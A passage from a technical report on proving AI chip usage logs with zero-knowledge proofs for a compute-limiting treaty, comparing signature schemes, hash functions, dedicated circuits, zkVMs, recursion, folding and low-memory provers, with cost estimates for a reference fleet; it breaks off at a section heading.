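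Ethereum's developers have worked on this problem because thousands of validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, sign at nearly the same time. Validators now use BLS signatures, which can be combined into one with simple algebra. According to the project's page *snark aggregation*, no known post-quantum scheme allows this, so the developers plan to give validators a hash-based scheme, XMSS, and prove that all the signatures are valid.

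The notes from *Beam call #2*, a developers' meeting, record that the general-purpose zkVMs SP1 and OpenVM performed badly even with precompiles, while a dedicated prover reached about 2,500 signatures a second. The developers have since built a minimal zkVM for the task. An earlier version, leanEthereum's *leanMultisig*, proved 554 signatures a second on an Apple M4 Max laptop processor. The current version, *leanVM*, proves 1,319 a second on the same type of processor, with about 124 bits of proven security and a proof of 338 kilobytes.

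The comparison of measured rates below assumes 100,000 signatures a day, one per chip in the reference fleet. The ECDSA figures come from single proofs, so batching could improve them. The M4 Max is also considerably faster than the M1.

| Signature check | Prover and machine | Time per signature | Time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256, ordinary software | SP1, M1 | About 100 seconds | 116 days |
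| ECDSA | ProveKit, M1 | 2.35 seconds | 65 hours |
| ECDSA, with a curve precompile | Miden, M1 | 0.35 seconds | 10 hours |
| XMSS, proof-friendly hash | leanVM, M4 Max | 0.8 milliseconds | 76 seconds |

leanVM could even handle 2.4 million hourly signatures in half an hour. With a signature on every record, the fleet would need 1,667 checks a second, slightly more than one M4 Max delivers. No other benchmark here comes as close to many chips each signing a log. Two differences matter, though. Validators' signatures are public, so Ethereum doesn't need the proof to hide them, and the chip operator would have to add that. Large groups of validators also sign the same vote, while every chip would sign a different log.

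The system is still in testing. *introducing leansig*, which presents the signature library, says about ten client teams are trying it. Software from the company LambdaClass started missing its time slots when a test network began combining proofs of signatures into further proofs. LambdaClass's *ethlambda* reports a threefold speedup from moving this work off the time-critical path and compiling for the specific processor. A daily log proof has a much looser deadline than these time slots.

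Less is available for ML-DSA. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) concludes that a group of signers would need either a general proof over all their signatures or one check per signature. LaBRADOR, a proof system designed for lattices, could supply the general proof, but *Lattice-based signature aggregation* describes its implementations as limited. *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation* (remix7531, 2026) presents a proof of concept for SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard that needs no key counter.

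### What chips can already do

Chips and their security processors commonly support SHA-256 and standard elliptic curves. Switching to a proof-friendly hash requires at least new firmware, and how much it reduces proving work depends on how often the chips sign. The table uses the R1CS counts above and assumes ECDSA signatures and a hash chain on each chip. The hash and signature counts are for different fields, so only large differences in the table are meaningful.

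| Signatures | SHA-256 log | Poseidon2 log |
|---|---|---|
| One per chip per hour | 7.4 trillion constraints a day | 3.7 trillion |
| One per chip per day | 3.9 trillion | 0.2 trillion |

Switching the hash only halves the work with hourly signatures, because one ECDSA check takes as much work as about 3,500 Poseidon2 hashes. With daily signatures, the switch cuts the work by a factor of 18.

That makes a mixed design attractive, in which the chip's firmware hashes the records with Poseidon2 and passes the day's final hash to the existing ECDSA signer. This needs no new hardware. It is also fast enough, since *BenX* measured about a microsecond for a Poseidon2 hash on an ordinary processor and the chip writes one record a minute. The difficulty is that the vendor has to change the firmware that the verifier trusts most, and adopt a hash function that people have spent less time trying to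 break than SHA-256.

If the vendor refuses, the operator can follow Bak and prove the standard hashes and signatures as they are, or convert the log once, where records leave the chips, by building a second tree over the same records with Poseidon2. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also use two hashes, SHA-256 for network traffic and Poseidon for the trainer's own data. Their traffic can reach hundreds of gigabytes a second, which is far too fast for Poseidon on current network hardware. A usage log of 4 gigabytes a day is small enough to avoid this problem, so the only reason to convert it is that the chips sign SHA-256 hashes.

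Someone must then show that the two trees contain the same records. A full proof of this must include every SHA-256 hash and chip signature once, so conversion doesn't reduce the work for the first claim. Later claims about the same day need only the Poseidon2 tree, so conversion is worthwhile for an operator that expects to answer several questions about one log.

A trusted gateway could do the conversion outside the proof. It would check the chips' signatures, rebuild the tree with Poseidon2 and sign the new root. Sie measured 0.07 milliseconds per P-256 check, so 100,000 signatures would take seven seconds. Computing 288 million Poseidon2 hashes would take one processor core about five minutes. The proof would then have to verify only one signature and no SHA-256 tree, but a dishonest gateway could insert invented records. The gateway would also see the entire log, so the operator would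 have to trust it as much as the verifier does.

Random checks remove the need for both the full proof and the gateway. The operator commits to the Poseidon2 tree, the verifier picks records at random, and the operator proves in zero knowledge that each one matches a record covered by a chip's signature. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that checking 4,605 samples would fail to detect a change to 1% of entries with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each chip signs a small SHA-256 tree of its records each day, these checks take about 10 billion constraints, compared with nearly 4 trillion for the full SHA-256 log.

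An operator that alters only 0.1% of the records escapes detection about once in a hundred attempts. It can hide at most 0.1% of what the fleet could do at full speed, which a verifier may be willing to tolerate. But the verifier has to choose the samples itself after it receives the root, because with the Fiat–Shamir transform the operator would need only about a hundred private tries to get samples that miss every altered record.

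## Choosing between a dedicated circuit and a zkVM

Once the operator knows which hashes and signatures its chips use, engineers have to write the log check in a form that a proof system accepts. They can write the equations for this one statement by hand, which gives a dedicated circuit, or write an ordinary Rust or C program and run it in a zkVM, a virtual processor whose execution the operator can prove. A dedicated circuit usually takes much less proving work, sometimes hundreds of times less, but a zkVM program takes far less time to write and is easier to change when the reporting rules change.

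### Writing the equations by hand

In Circom, a widely used circuit language, some lines compute values and others constrain them. Guibas gives the example of splitting a number into bits, where `out[i] <-- (in >> i) & 1` computes a bit and `out[i] * (out[i] - 1) === 0` requires it to be 0 or 1. A dishonest prover can replace the computation with anything, so only the constraint restricts the value. If an engineer left out the constraint in the four-record example, every test with honest data would still pass, but the operator could lower its total by entering 96 as the lowest "bit" of a counter.

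The separation also makes circuits efficient, because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. *zkStrudul* (Krishnan, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a square root, where the prover computes y outside the proof and the circuit checks only that y² = x. Similarly, the operator can sort its log outside the proof and have the circuit check only the order.

The disadvantage is that engineers must maintain one piece of code that prepares the inputs and another that checks them. Krishnan and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the two can ruin security. Their language, zkStrudul, generates both from a single source.

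Circuits also lack real branches. If a circuit must accept either of two signature schemes without revealing which one a chip used, it contains the equations for both, and the prover does the work for both. ECDSA takes 1.5 million constraints and the hash-based scheme LMS takes 13 million, so each check would take 14.5 million. Engineers can avoid this by giving each kind of chip its own table, but this adds another design decision they must get right.

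### How a zkVM proves an ordinary program

In Rust, the core of the check for one chip is a short loop:

```rust
for r in &records {
    assert_eq!(r.minute, last_minute + 1);
    assert!(r.counter <= MAX_PER_MINUTE);
    total += r.counter as u64;
    hash = sha256(&hash, r);
    last_minute = r.minute;
}
```

If an assertion fails, the program stops and the operator has no successful run to prove. After the loop, the program checks the chip's signature on the last hash and moves on to the next chip. At the end, it compares the fleet's total with the limit.

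A standard compiler turns the program into code for the RISC-V instruction set. According to Guibas, RISC-V suits zkVMs because it needs no license, common compilers already support it, and it has fewer than 60 instructions, each of which needs its own constraints. The verifier compiles the same source code and keeps a fingerprint of the result to identify which program a proof is about.

**Running and recording.** The prover runs the program on the real log and records every step in an execution trace, including the position in the program, the instruction, its inputs and its result. The steps must run in order, but the proving that follows can be spread over many machines. *Pushing the limits of RISC-V emulation* (Shukla, 2026) therefore describes execution as a growing bottleneck in OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom. A test program that took about 100 milliseconds as native code on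 a laptop took three or four seconds in OpenVM's interpreter.

**Proving each instruction.** Suppose that at step 7 the program adds a counter of 5 to a total of 3. The trace says that the instruction at this position is an addition, that its inputs are 3 and 5, and that its result is 8. For 32-bit numbers, the rule for addition is

a + b = c + 2³² · k, with k(k − 1) = 0

where k is the carry. A prover with a 31-bit field applies the rule to smaller pieces of each number.

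A single table with columns for every type of instruction would waste a lot of space. With ten types at 20 columns each, 1,000 steps would fill 200,000 cells, although each step would use only 20 of its 200 cells. SP1 has a separate table for each type, so the same steps fill 20,000 cells, plus those of a main table that tracks the program's position. The prover then has to show that the tables agree, which it does with a lookup argument.

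The program keeps its total in memory, and the prover must show that every read returns the value last written to that address. SP1 logs each access as a time, an address and a value. Suppose the total is stored at address 100 and starts at 0. At step 7 the program reads 0 and writes 3, and at step 19 it reads 3 and writes 8.

| | Entries |
|---|---|
| Written | (0, 100, 0), (7, 100, 3), (19, 100, 8) |
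| Read back | (0, 100, 0), (7, 100, 3), and (19, 100, 8) at the end |

The two lists must match. If the operator pretends at step 19 that the total was 1, the second list contains (7, 100, 1), which is missing from the first. The prover also shows that each read comes later than the write it refers to, since otherwise a program could read values that had not yet been written.

**Calling precompiles.** For a hash or a signature check, the program can call a precompile, a dedicated circuit inside the zkVM with its own table. The main program only passes the inputs and collects the result. A precompile is the same kind of circuit that engineers would write by hand, but the zkVM's developers write it once for all their users.

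The prover splits a long run into segments, proves each one, and merges the proofs into a single proof, which the Ethereum Foundation calls a "proof of proofs" in an outline.

### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument shows that every entry in one list also appears in a table, without comparing the entries one by one. For example, the table for the XOR of two bits, again in the field of 97 elements, has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with the result in the third place. The program has used XOR three times, once as 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and twice as 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

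The prover commits to these three uses and to how often it used each table row: 0, 1, 0 and 2 times. Only then does the verifier pick two random numbers, say 10 and 20. The prover uses 10 to squeeze each row (a, b, c) into the single number a + 10b + 10²c. The four table rows become 0, 13, 4 and 11. It then has to show that

1/(20 − 13) + 1/(20 − 11) + 1/(20 − 11) = 1 · 1/(20 − 13) + 2 · 1/(20 − 11)

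The left side has one term for each use and the right side has one for each table row, weighted by its count. Modulo 97, 1/7 is 14 and 1/9 is 54, so both sides equal 25.

Suppose the operator claims that 1 ⊕ 1 = 1 in one of the three cases. That entry becomes 14, its term becomes 1/6 = 81, and the left side changes to 52. The operator could match 52 with suitable counts, but it had to commit to the counts before it knew the random numbers. In a field of realistic size, its chance of guessing suitable counts is negligible.

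SP1 uses arguments of this kind to connect its tables, so the result of an addition in the main table must appear in the addition table. Range checks work the same way, with a table of the permitted values.

Jolt, the zkVM from the investment firm a16z crypto, relies on lookups for nearly everything. A table of the XOR of every pair of 32-bit numbers would have 2⁶⁴ rows, far too many to write down. But the table follows a simple formula,

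x ⊕ y = Σ 2ⁱ · (xᵢ + yᵢ − 2xᵢyᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the bits of the two numbers. As a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* explains, the verifier evaluates such a formula at a random point for each type of instruction. Neither side needs to build the table.

### Cycles per usage record

We can estimate the cycles per record by counting instructions. In this example, each record holds a 4-byte minute and a 4-byte counter in trillions of FLOPs, and the chip's identity appears only at the start of its chain. With the previous 32-byte hash, the input is 40 bytes. One SHA-256 block has room for 55, which leaves 15 bytes for random padding.

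| Step | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Load the minute and the counter | 2 |
| Check that the minute is the next one | 2 |
| Check the counter against its maximum | 1 |
| Add the counter to a 64-bit total | 3 |
| Move on to the next record | 2 |
| Copy the record, padding and previous hash into the hash's input | 26 |
| Compute SHA-256 in software | About 4,000 |

The last figure follows from the structure of SHA-256. The base RISC-V instruction set has no rotate instruction, so each rotation takes two shifts and one operation to combine the results. One round takes 38 instructions: 22 for Σ₀ and Σ₁, 7 for Ch and Maj, 7 additions and 2 loads. The 64 rounds therefore take 2,432 instructions. The 48 derived message words take 26 instructions each, or 1,248 in total, and reading the input and updating the hash takes about 180 more.

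That gives 3,860 for careful code, and compiled code will probably need more. RISC-V has only 32 registers, so compilers constantly move values to memory and back, which adds more work to proving a program than to running it on a real processor. Alt's *Faster zkVM proofs via WebAssembly and crush* reports that a program computing 25,000 Keccak hashes was 1.58 times faster to prove when compiled to WebAssembly, another instruction format, than when compiled to RISC-V. Parsing records with a general-purpose library instead of reading fixed positions would also add cycles.

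The signature check needs to be included too. Bak measured 3.9 million cycles for a P-256 check in SP1, which comes to about 2,700 cycles per record if each chip signs once a day, or 65,000 if it signs hourly.

A precompile removes nearly all of an operation's cycles, but the prover still has to fill and prove the precompile's table. Guibas says precompiles can make certain workloads ten times faster. *vApps* (2025), which presents a framework for blockchain applications, reports that precompiles can accelerate proving by more than 95%. The estimate below assumes a 95% saving and expresses the precompile's work as an equivalent number of cycles.

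| | Read, check and add | Hash | Share of daily signature | Total per record | Reference fleet, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in software | 40 | 4,000 | 2,700 | 6,740 | 970 billion |
| SHA-256 precompile | 40 | 200 | 2,700 | 2,940 | 423 billion |
| SHA-256 and signature precompiles | 40 | 200 | 135 | 375 | 54 billion |

The signature precompile is therefore as important as the hash precompile even with one signature per chip per day, and it would matter much more with hourly signatures.

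The newest version of Jolt proves 10 million cycles a second on a MacBook using its graphics processor, according to The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance*. At that rate, the software version takes 27 hours to prove each day of records, so it can't keep up. The version with both precompiles takes 1.5 hours, or 2.8 hours if each precompile saves only 90%. These figures exclude the work of combining segments.

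A dedicated circuit for the same record needs about 27,000 constraints: 26,000 for the hash, 1,000 for the record's share of an ECDSA check and 20 for the arithmetic. Each of the zkVM's 6,740 cycles is a much larger unit of work than a constraint. A typical instruction reads two registers and writes one, so the 4,000 cycles of a software hash involve up to 12,000 register accesses, and the prover has to show that they are all consistent. It also has to prove that each instruction is the right one at that point in the program. A dedicated circuit has no registers or instructions, so its prover does neither.

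### Circuits and zkVMs on the same machine

The *Benchmarks Report* allows a direct comparison because it tested eight circuit systems and seven zkVMs on the same tasks and the same model of Apple M1 computer. It generated the inputs automatically and recorded proving time and memory use.

| Task | Dedicated circuit | zkVM | zkVM time divided by circuit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 of 2,048 bytes | Binius64: 0.103 seconds | Miden: 35.6 seconds | 346 |
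| SHA-256 of 2,048 bytes | Spartan2: 0.523 seconds | Ligetron: about 5 seconds | About 10 |
| Poseidon2 | Barretenberg: 0.385 seconds | Ligetron: 0.403 seconds | 1.05 |
| One ECDSA signature | Barretenberg: 1.14 seconds | Miden: 0.346 seconds | 0.3 |

Miden was far slower than the circuits on SHA-256 but faster on ECDSA, for which it has a precompile. It used 11.1 gigabytes of memory for SHA-256, compared with 160 megabytes for Binius64, but only 36 megabytes for ECDSA.

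The ratio of 346 overstates the overhead of the virtual machine itself, because part of Binius64's advantage on SHA-256 comes from its binary field. Isolating that overhead would require testing a circuit and a zkVM with the same proof system. The ratio is still relevant to an operator choosing between the two, because the operator can pick the proof system along with the circuit.

Microsoft Research has since published much faster dedicated systems. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports proving 255,000 SHA-256 hashes a second on the 12 performance cores of an M4 Max laptop, without using its graphics processor. At that rate, proving the fleet's 144 million daily record hashes would take about nine and a half minutes. Proving them as software in Jolt would take 16 hours, even with a graphics processor. BinarySpartan also proved the 2,048-byte hash in 6.2 milliseconds.

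This weakens the case for changing the chips' hash function. Plonky3 still proves Poseidon2 hashes about three times as fast, and on fewer processor threads, but the gap is no longer hundreds of times. BinarySpartan would also suit LMS signatures. At 500 hashes each, 100,000 daily signatures would add 50 million hashes, which would take a little over three minutes to prove. Proving all of a day's hashes would then take about 13 minutes on one laptop, excluding the work of linking them into chains and a tree. The abstract of *BinarySpartan* does not mention zero knowledge, so the operator might have to add it.

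Microsoft Research's *Vega* is a dedicated system that proves a person's age from a mobile driver's license without revealing the license. For a typical license of about 2 kilobytes, generating the proof takes 92 milliseconds on an ordinary device, and checking it takes another 23. Much of this speed comes from designing the circuit around lookups.

A license is a signed file about the size of an hour of 28-byte records from one chip. If proving a statement about an hourly log took as long as proving one about a license, three devices could keep up with the whole reference fleet. But each proof is 108 kilobytes, so the 2.4 million proofs for one day would fill about 260 gigabytes, more than sixty times the size of that day's logs. The operator would have to merge the proofs.

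Microsoft Research announced Magnetar in October 2026, and it is meant to make such proofs available for general programs. Setty's *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* describes it as a way to verify the results of a computation without repeating it or exposing sensitive data. Developers can write in standard programming languages, and Microsoft promises major speed gains and resistance to quantum computers.

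If Magnetar brought general programs close to BinarySpartan's speed, there would be little reason to write a log circuit by hand. But "major speed gains" is too vague for a cost estimate, which needs a rate on a stated machine and a known baseline. BinarySpartan's figures can't be used to estimate Magnetar's speed, because they cover a fixed circuit with no instructions or program memory to prove.

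### Development, audits and changing rules

Guibas describes a dedicated circuit for checking Ethereum's aggregated signatures, which took two cryptography engineers about three months and 20,000 lines of code. Deployment and audits took about a month each, and the audit cost six figures. With SP1, developers could turn an existing Rust implementation of Ethereum into a working prover within a week, according to Guibas, whose company sells this approach. The signature circuit was unusually difficult, and a log circuit should take less work because it could reuse existing circuits for SHA-256 and ECDSA.

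A zkVM program is also easier for the verifier to review than a circuit. The rules about missing minutes, counters and limits might take a few hundred lines of Rust, which many government programmers could read. Reviewing a circuit would require looking for missing constraints, which is a job for specialists.

But the verifier also has to trust the zkVM and the compiler, and a zkVM is large. Jolt's core has about 35,000 lines of code. The auditing firm zkSecurity split its 2026 review of OpenVM 2.0 into four phases, and the first alone took two consultants four weeks. All users of a zkVM can share such an audit, whereas an operator with a dedicated circuit has to pay for its own. Several zkVMs have had serious bugs, and a shared zkVM is also a more attractive target for attackers.

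The clearest advantage of a zkVM is that it is easier to update when the rules change. A regulator might count 8-bit operations at half weight, or exempt chips that serve hospitals. In a zkVM, a programmer changes a few lines, and the verifier reviews them and records the new program's fingerprint. The same change to a dedicated circuit requires new equations, a new audit and, with Groth16, a new setup ceremony.

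Switching from one zkVM to another is difficult. *Ethereum zkVM Interoperability* (Wedderburn and Bugaj, 2026) notes that each has its own compilation target, precompile interface and way of handling input, so supporting three can mean three separate integrations. The common standards it proposes would help treaty partners who want proofs from two independent zkVMs, so that a bug in one would not be enough to forge a result.

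According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, most zkVMs can hide the log only if the prover wraps the result in a second, computationally intensive proof. Jolt gained zero knowledge without this step, adding 3 kilobytes to the proof and almost no extra time. The time estimates above use Jolt's fastest version, which came later, and according to the documentation in a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha*, zero-knowledge support is something to check for each version.

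### A custom precompile for log records

An operator can also combine the two approaches by adding its own precompile to a zkVM. OpenVM is designed for such extensions. A precompile for usage records would take a record, the previous hash and the running total, and do the range check, the addition and the hash in one step. The Rust program would still handle the roster, the exceptions and the limit.

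A custom precompile would save little if the zkVM already has precompiles for SHA-256 and the signature scheme. In the estimate above, reading, checking and adding take 40 of the 375 cycles per record, so even a precompile that did this work in zero cycles would cut the total by only 11%. To get that saving, the operator would have to pay for an audit of the new circuit code.

A custom precompile makes more sense for an operation that the zkVM doesn't support yet. If the chips sign with LMS or ML-DSA, for example, checking signatures in software could easily take more work than everything else. A new precompile brings back the risks of a hand-written circuit, but an ordinary library that accepts values from the prover can do so too. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes an OpenVM library that did not fully check such a value, which allowed a dishonest prover to forge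 the result of a cryptographic test even though the core proof system was sound.

The most promising design splits the statement into the parts that rarely change and the parts that often do. Chips in the field will keep the same hash and signature scheme for years, so a dedicated circuit for those could stay in use for just as long. The circuit would prove that a table of counters comes from correctly signed logs and commit to that table with Poseidon2. A zkVM program would then open the table and apply the current rules, so changing the rules would not require changing the circuit. The extra Poseidon2 hashing would take little proving work.

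A zkVM with standard precompiles is the better starting point while the rules are still unsettled. Its extra proving work takes a few hours of laptop time per day of records, which matters less than spending three months engineering a circuit that the next rule change might make obsolete. A dedicated circuit becomes more attractive if the chips sign hourly or write a record every second, because the proving work then grows many times over while the effort of writing the circuit stays the same.

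## Splitting an endless log and combining the proofs

The time estimates so far assume that the prover can hold the whole statement in memory. It can't do that for a usage log, because it stores far more than the records. It keeps every bit of every hash, plus the tables and trees it builds from them. *Hobbit* (Pappas and Papadopoulos, 2025) gives the example of hashing 16,384 elements with SHA-256, which needs at most 40 kilobytes of memory. Proving that hashing takes 8 gigabytes with Groth16 and 32 gigabytes with PLONK.

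zkVMs have the same problem. For Jolt, a16z crypto's *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown* gives a figure of about 700 megabytes per million cycles. A day of the reference fleet takes the equivalent of 54 billion cycles with both precompiles, so a single proof would need about 38 terabytes of memory. A month would need more than a petabyte, and the log keeps growing after that.

The operator can prove the log in pieces and combine the proofs, or merge the pieces first and prove only the result. It can also keep one long proof and have the prover reread the data instead of storing it.

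### Segments and recursion

RISC Zero's *Using Continuations to Prove Any EVM Transaction* describes how the company's zkVM splits a long run into segments, starting a new one after a set number of cycles. At each boundary, the zkVM records the position in the program and a Merkle root of the whole memory. If one segment ends with a running total of 8 in memory, the next must start with the same total, or the two roots would differ.

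Each segment's proof shows that the program gets from one state to another, say from A to B. One quick run of the program produces all the states at the segment boundaries, and many machines can then prove the segments at the same time.

Recursion combines these proofs into one. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can prove that it checked a proof from A to B and another from B to C. This joins the two into a proof from A to C. Four segments take two joins in the first round and one in the second. N segments take N − 1 joins in about log₂ N rounds.

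RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes a separate circuit for combining proofs, with fewer columns than the main circuit and instructions suited to cryptography. The circuit first "lifts" each segment's proof by producing a new proof that the original is valid. Lifted proofs all take the same time to check, regardless of segment length. The circuit then joins them in pairs until one proof of about 200 kilobytes remains. For blockchains, a last step wraps that proof in a Groth16 proof.

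A regulator doesn't need the smaller proof that a wrapper produces, but most zkVMs rely on the wrapper to hide the private data. The operator can therefore leave it out only if the inner proof is already zero-knowledge. For other zkVMs, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis of the Ethereum Foundation list final-proof size targets of 600 KiB with 100 bits of provable security by May 2026, and 300 KiB with 128 bits by December.

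Checking a hash-based proof mostly means recomputing Merkle paths, so we can roughly estimate the work in a recursive step by counting hashes. For a segment with 2²⁰ rows, extended fourfold, an opening takes 22 hashes. If each FRI round merges sixteen values at once, each tree is sixteen times smaller than the one before. One spot check then takes 22 + 18 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 2 = 72 hashes, and fifty take 3,600.

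With segments of a million cycles, the reference fleet has 54,000 segments a day. Each needs one lift, which checks one proof, and the roughly 54,000 joins check two proofs each. That makes 162,000 checks and about 580 million hashes, four times the 144 million in the logs themselves. This is practical because recursive systems use a proof-friendly hash for their own trees, even if the log uses SHA-256. At the 780,000 Poseidon2 hashes a second that Plonky3 reached on a desktop processor, a day's recursion hashes would take about 12 minutes.

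The circuit for a recursive step must include the verifier's field arithmetic as well as its hashing. In its audit of OpenVM 2.0, zkSecurity counted 39 connected constraint tables in the recursive verifier. A mistake in any of them could let an operator forge the final proof. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) therefore asks zkVM teams to document their recursion precisely enough for independent review.

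Longer segments reduce the overhead. With 16 million cycles per segment, the fleet would have about 3,400 segments a day. Each check would take slightly more hashes, but the daily total would fall to about 50 million, a twelfth of the earlier figure. The prover would need about sixteen times as much memory per segment, so the best length is usually the longest that fits in one GPU's memory.

A usage log also splits naturally by chip. Checking one chip's log for a day takes 1,440 × 375 = 540,000 cycles, which fits in one segment of a million cycles, the size a16z crypto gives as typical. The operator can run the checking program once per chip, or once per batch of chips, without passing memory from one run to the next. Each proof outputs a commitment to the batch's total, and the joins add up the totals. If a machine fails, the operator repeats only that machine's batch.

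### Folding

With recursion, the prover makes a complete proof for every segment and another for every join. Folding postpones nearly all of that work. It merges two sets of values for the same equations into one. Apart from a negligible chance of error, the merged set satisfies the equations only if both originals did. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla) introduced folding schemes and built a proof system from one.

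Suppose each record contains a busy time a, a rate b and an amount of work c, and the rule is a · b = c. One record has 3 · 5 = 15 and another has 2 · 4 = 8. Simply adding them fails, because (3 + 2) · (5 + 4) is 45 and not 15 + 8 = 23. Nova loosens the rule to

a · b = u · c + e

where u is a scaling factor and e is an error term. An ordinary record has u = 1 and e = 0. The prover computes a cross term from the two records,

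t = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − u₁c₂ − u₂c₁ = 12 + 10 − 8 − 15 = −1

and commits to it. Only then does the verifier choose a random weight, say 10. The prover adds ten times the second record to the first, modulo 97 as before, and sets e to 10t.

| | a | b | c | u | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 3 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Second record | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged | 23 | 45 | 95 | 11 | 87 |

The merged record satisfies the loosened rule, since 23 · 45 and 11 · 95 + 87 are both 65 modulo 97. If the operator had claimed that 2 · 4 = 9, the merged c would be 8, and the rule would hold only with e = 74. The operator could easily find a cross term that gives 74 once it knew the weight, but it had to commit to the cross term first, and any fixed choice works for at most two of the 97 possible weights. In a field of realistic size, the chance of drawing such a weight is negligible.

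When both inputs are merged records, the new error term is e₁ + r · t + r² · e₂, where r is the weight. A real step has many equations, each with its own error term, but they all use the same weight.

The verifier doesn't need to see any of these values. Nova commits to them with points on an elliptic curve, and such commitments can be added. For example, a commitment to 3 plus ten times a commitment to 2 is a commitment to 23. The verifier merges the commitments with a few curve operations, no matter how many equations the step contains.

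Nova uses folding to achieve incrementally verifiable computation (IVC), in which the prover extends a proof one step at a time and the work of checking it does not grow with the number of steps. Each step's circuit checks the new records and verifies that the prover correctly folded the previous step into a running instance. Kothapalli and colleagues measured the folding check at about 20,000 constraints, about 12,000 of them for two multiplications on the curve. A circuit for one SHA-256 hash takes more constraints than that. Verifying a full proof at each step would take over ten times as many constraints as the folding check with a Groth16-style proof, and over a hundred times as many with the hash-based system included in their comparison.

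On a server with 16 processor cores, Nova's prover took about a microsecond per constraint, or one second for a step of a million constraints. Turning the running instance into a short proof took about 24 microseconds per constraint, or 25 seconds for a step of that size. The proof is zero-knowledge and 8 to 9 kilobytes long. The running instance is not zero-knowledge, but this doesn't matter as long as the operator doesn't share it.

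The drawback is that the steps form a chain. Each circuit takes in the running instance from the previous step, so the prover must finish one step before starting the next. A day of the reference fleet's log takes 3.9 trillion constraints with SHA-256 and daily signatures. At one microsecond per constraint, a single chain would take 45 days to prove that day's log. The operator could run at least 45 chains over different groups of chips and fold their results together. However, a step that merges two running instances needs a larger checking circuit, because both instances have error terms.

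Later schemes do less work per step. Mova, from Dimitriou, Garreta and colleagues, avoids committing to the error and cross terms. Its prover is about 5 to 10 times faster than Nova's if the private values are small, as they are in a SHA-256 circuit, where nearly all of them are single bits. Mova's prover is also about 1.5 times faster than that of HyperNova, another successor to Nova, so HyperNova's is roughly three to seven times faster than Nova's when the values are small. Even at Mova's speed, the single chain would take 4.5 to 9 days.

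HyperNova folds with the sum-check protocol, which allows equations with more than one multiplication, such as Poseidon2's fifth power. When it folds the steps of a processor, the prover does work only for the instruction the program ran. HyperNova can also hide the data by folding in a random instance at the end. Jolt uses a related trick for its zero-knowledge mode, which relies on Nova's folding, according to a16z crypto. ProtoStar, published in 2023, supports lookup tables, and the prover's work in each step does not depend on the size of the table, so it would suit range checks on counters.

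Nova, HyperNova and ProtoStar normally use elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would break. Lattice-based folding aims to fix this, but lattice commitments are secure only for small numbers, and folding makes numbers grow. Merging two bits with a weight of 10 can give 11, and merging two such results can give 121. LatticeFold+ and Neo, both from 2025, split the grown values back into small digits and prove that the digits are small. LatticeFold+ has a prover five to ten times faster than that of its predecessor, LatticeFold, but an operator would need the time per step in seconds to set a budget, which this ratio doesn't give. In Neo, committing to small values takes the prover less work, which again suits logs full of bits.

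Jolt also has a lattice version, but it uses lattices for ordinary commitments, not for folding. According to a16z crypto's documentation, users cannot yet combine that version with zero knowledge, which rules it out for confidential logs. An operator that needs quantum resistance now would do better with hash-based segments and recursion.

### Provers that reread the log

Sum-check provers can save memory by reading the data several times. In the earlier four-record example, the counters were 3, 5, 2 and 4. For the first message, the prover needs only the sums 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 4 = 6, which it can build up while reading the records one at a time. If the verifier then picks 10, the prover needs 3 + 10 · (2 − 3) = −7 and 5 + 10 · (4 − 5) = −5. A conventional prover computes these from a copy of the log in memory, whereas a streaming prover rereads the log.

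In a zkVM, the prover would rerun the program instead of rereading a file. Rerunning it for every round would take far too long, but newer algorithms complete many rounds per run. After the first run, the prover can also work on different parts of the program in parallel. Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) show how to build Jolt this way without recursion, with a slowdown potentially well below a factor of two.

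a16z crypto expects this to keep memory at a few gigabytes for programs of any length, plus whatever the program itself needs. Its documentation still lists the streaming prover as work in progress, so the slowdown is a projection. The current prover uses memory in proportion to the number of cycles, at up to 2 gigabytes per million.

Finished low-memory provers exist for circuits. *Scribe* (Baweja, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prover's working data on disk and reads and writes it strictly in order. It proved a circuit of 2²⁸ gates, about 268 million, in an hour and a half on a 12-core server, using less than 750 megabytes of memory and 145 gigabytes of disk. *Scribe* took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as HyperPlonk, the in-memory system it is based on, and less than three times as long with artificially slow disks.

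*Hobbit* recomputes data instead of storing it. Pappas and Papadopoulos used it to prove a circuit of the same size in 1.1 hours on a single processor thread, with 4.2 gigabytes of memory in total. Evaluating the circuit without a proof already takes 3.1 gigabytes. Hobbit needs no secret setup and should resist quantum computers, but its proofs are larger, at 6 megabytes for a batch of 32,768 AES encryptions.

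Neither system is fast enough for the fleet. At 27,000 gates a record, 2²⁸ gates cover about 10,000 records, which the reference fleet writes in six seconds. Proving those six seconds takes more than an hour, so keeping up would require hundreds of machines, and the operator would have to split the log among them anyway. Low-memory provers are more useful for answering occasional questions about a few chips, or for making each segment longer.

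However, there is a theoretical argument against recursion. Security proofs for non-interactive systems usually treat the hash function as an ideal source of randomness, which has no program code. A recursive prover has to write the hash function's code into a circuit, so the usual security proof no longer applies. Pappas and Papadopoulos count this as a main disadvantage of recursion. In Nova, Kothapalli and colleagues explicitly assume that the system stays secure with a real hash function. For a treaty, that assumption is probably a smaller worry than bugs in the recursive verifier, but a government's cryptographers would want to know about it.

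### A running total with a proof every hour

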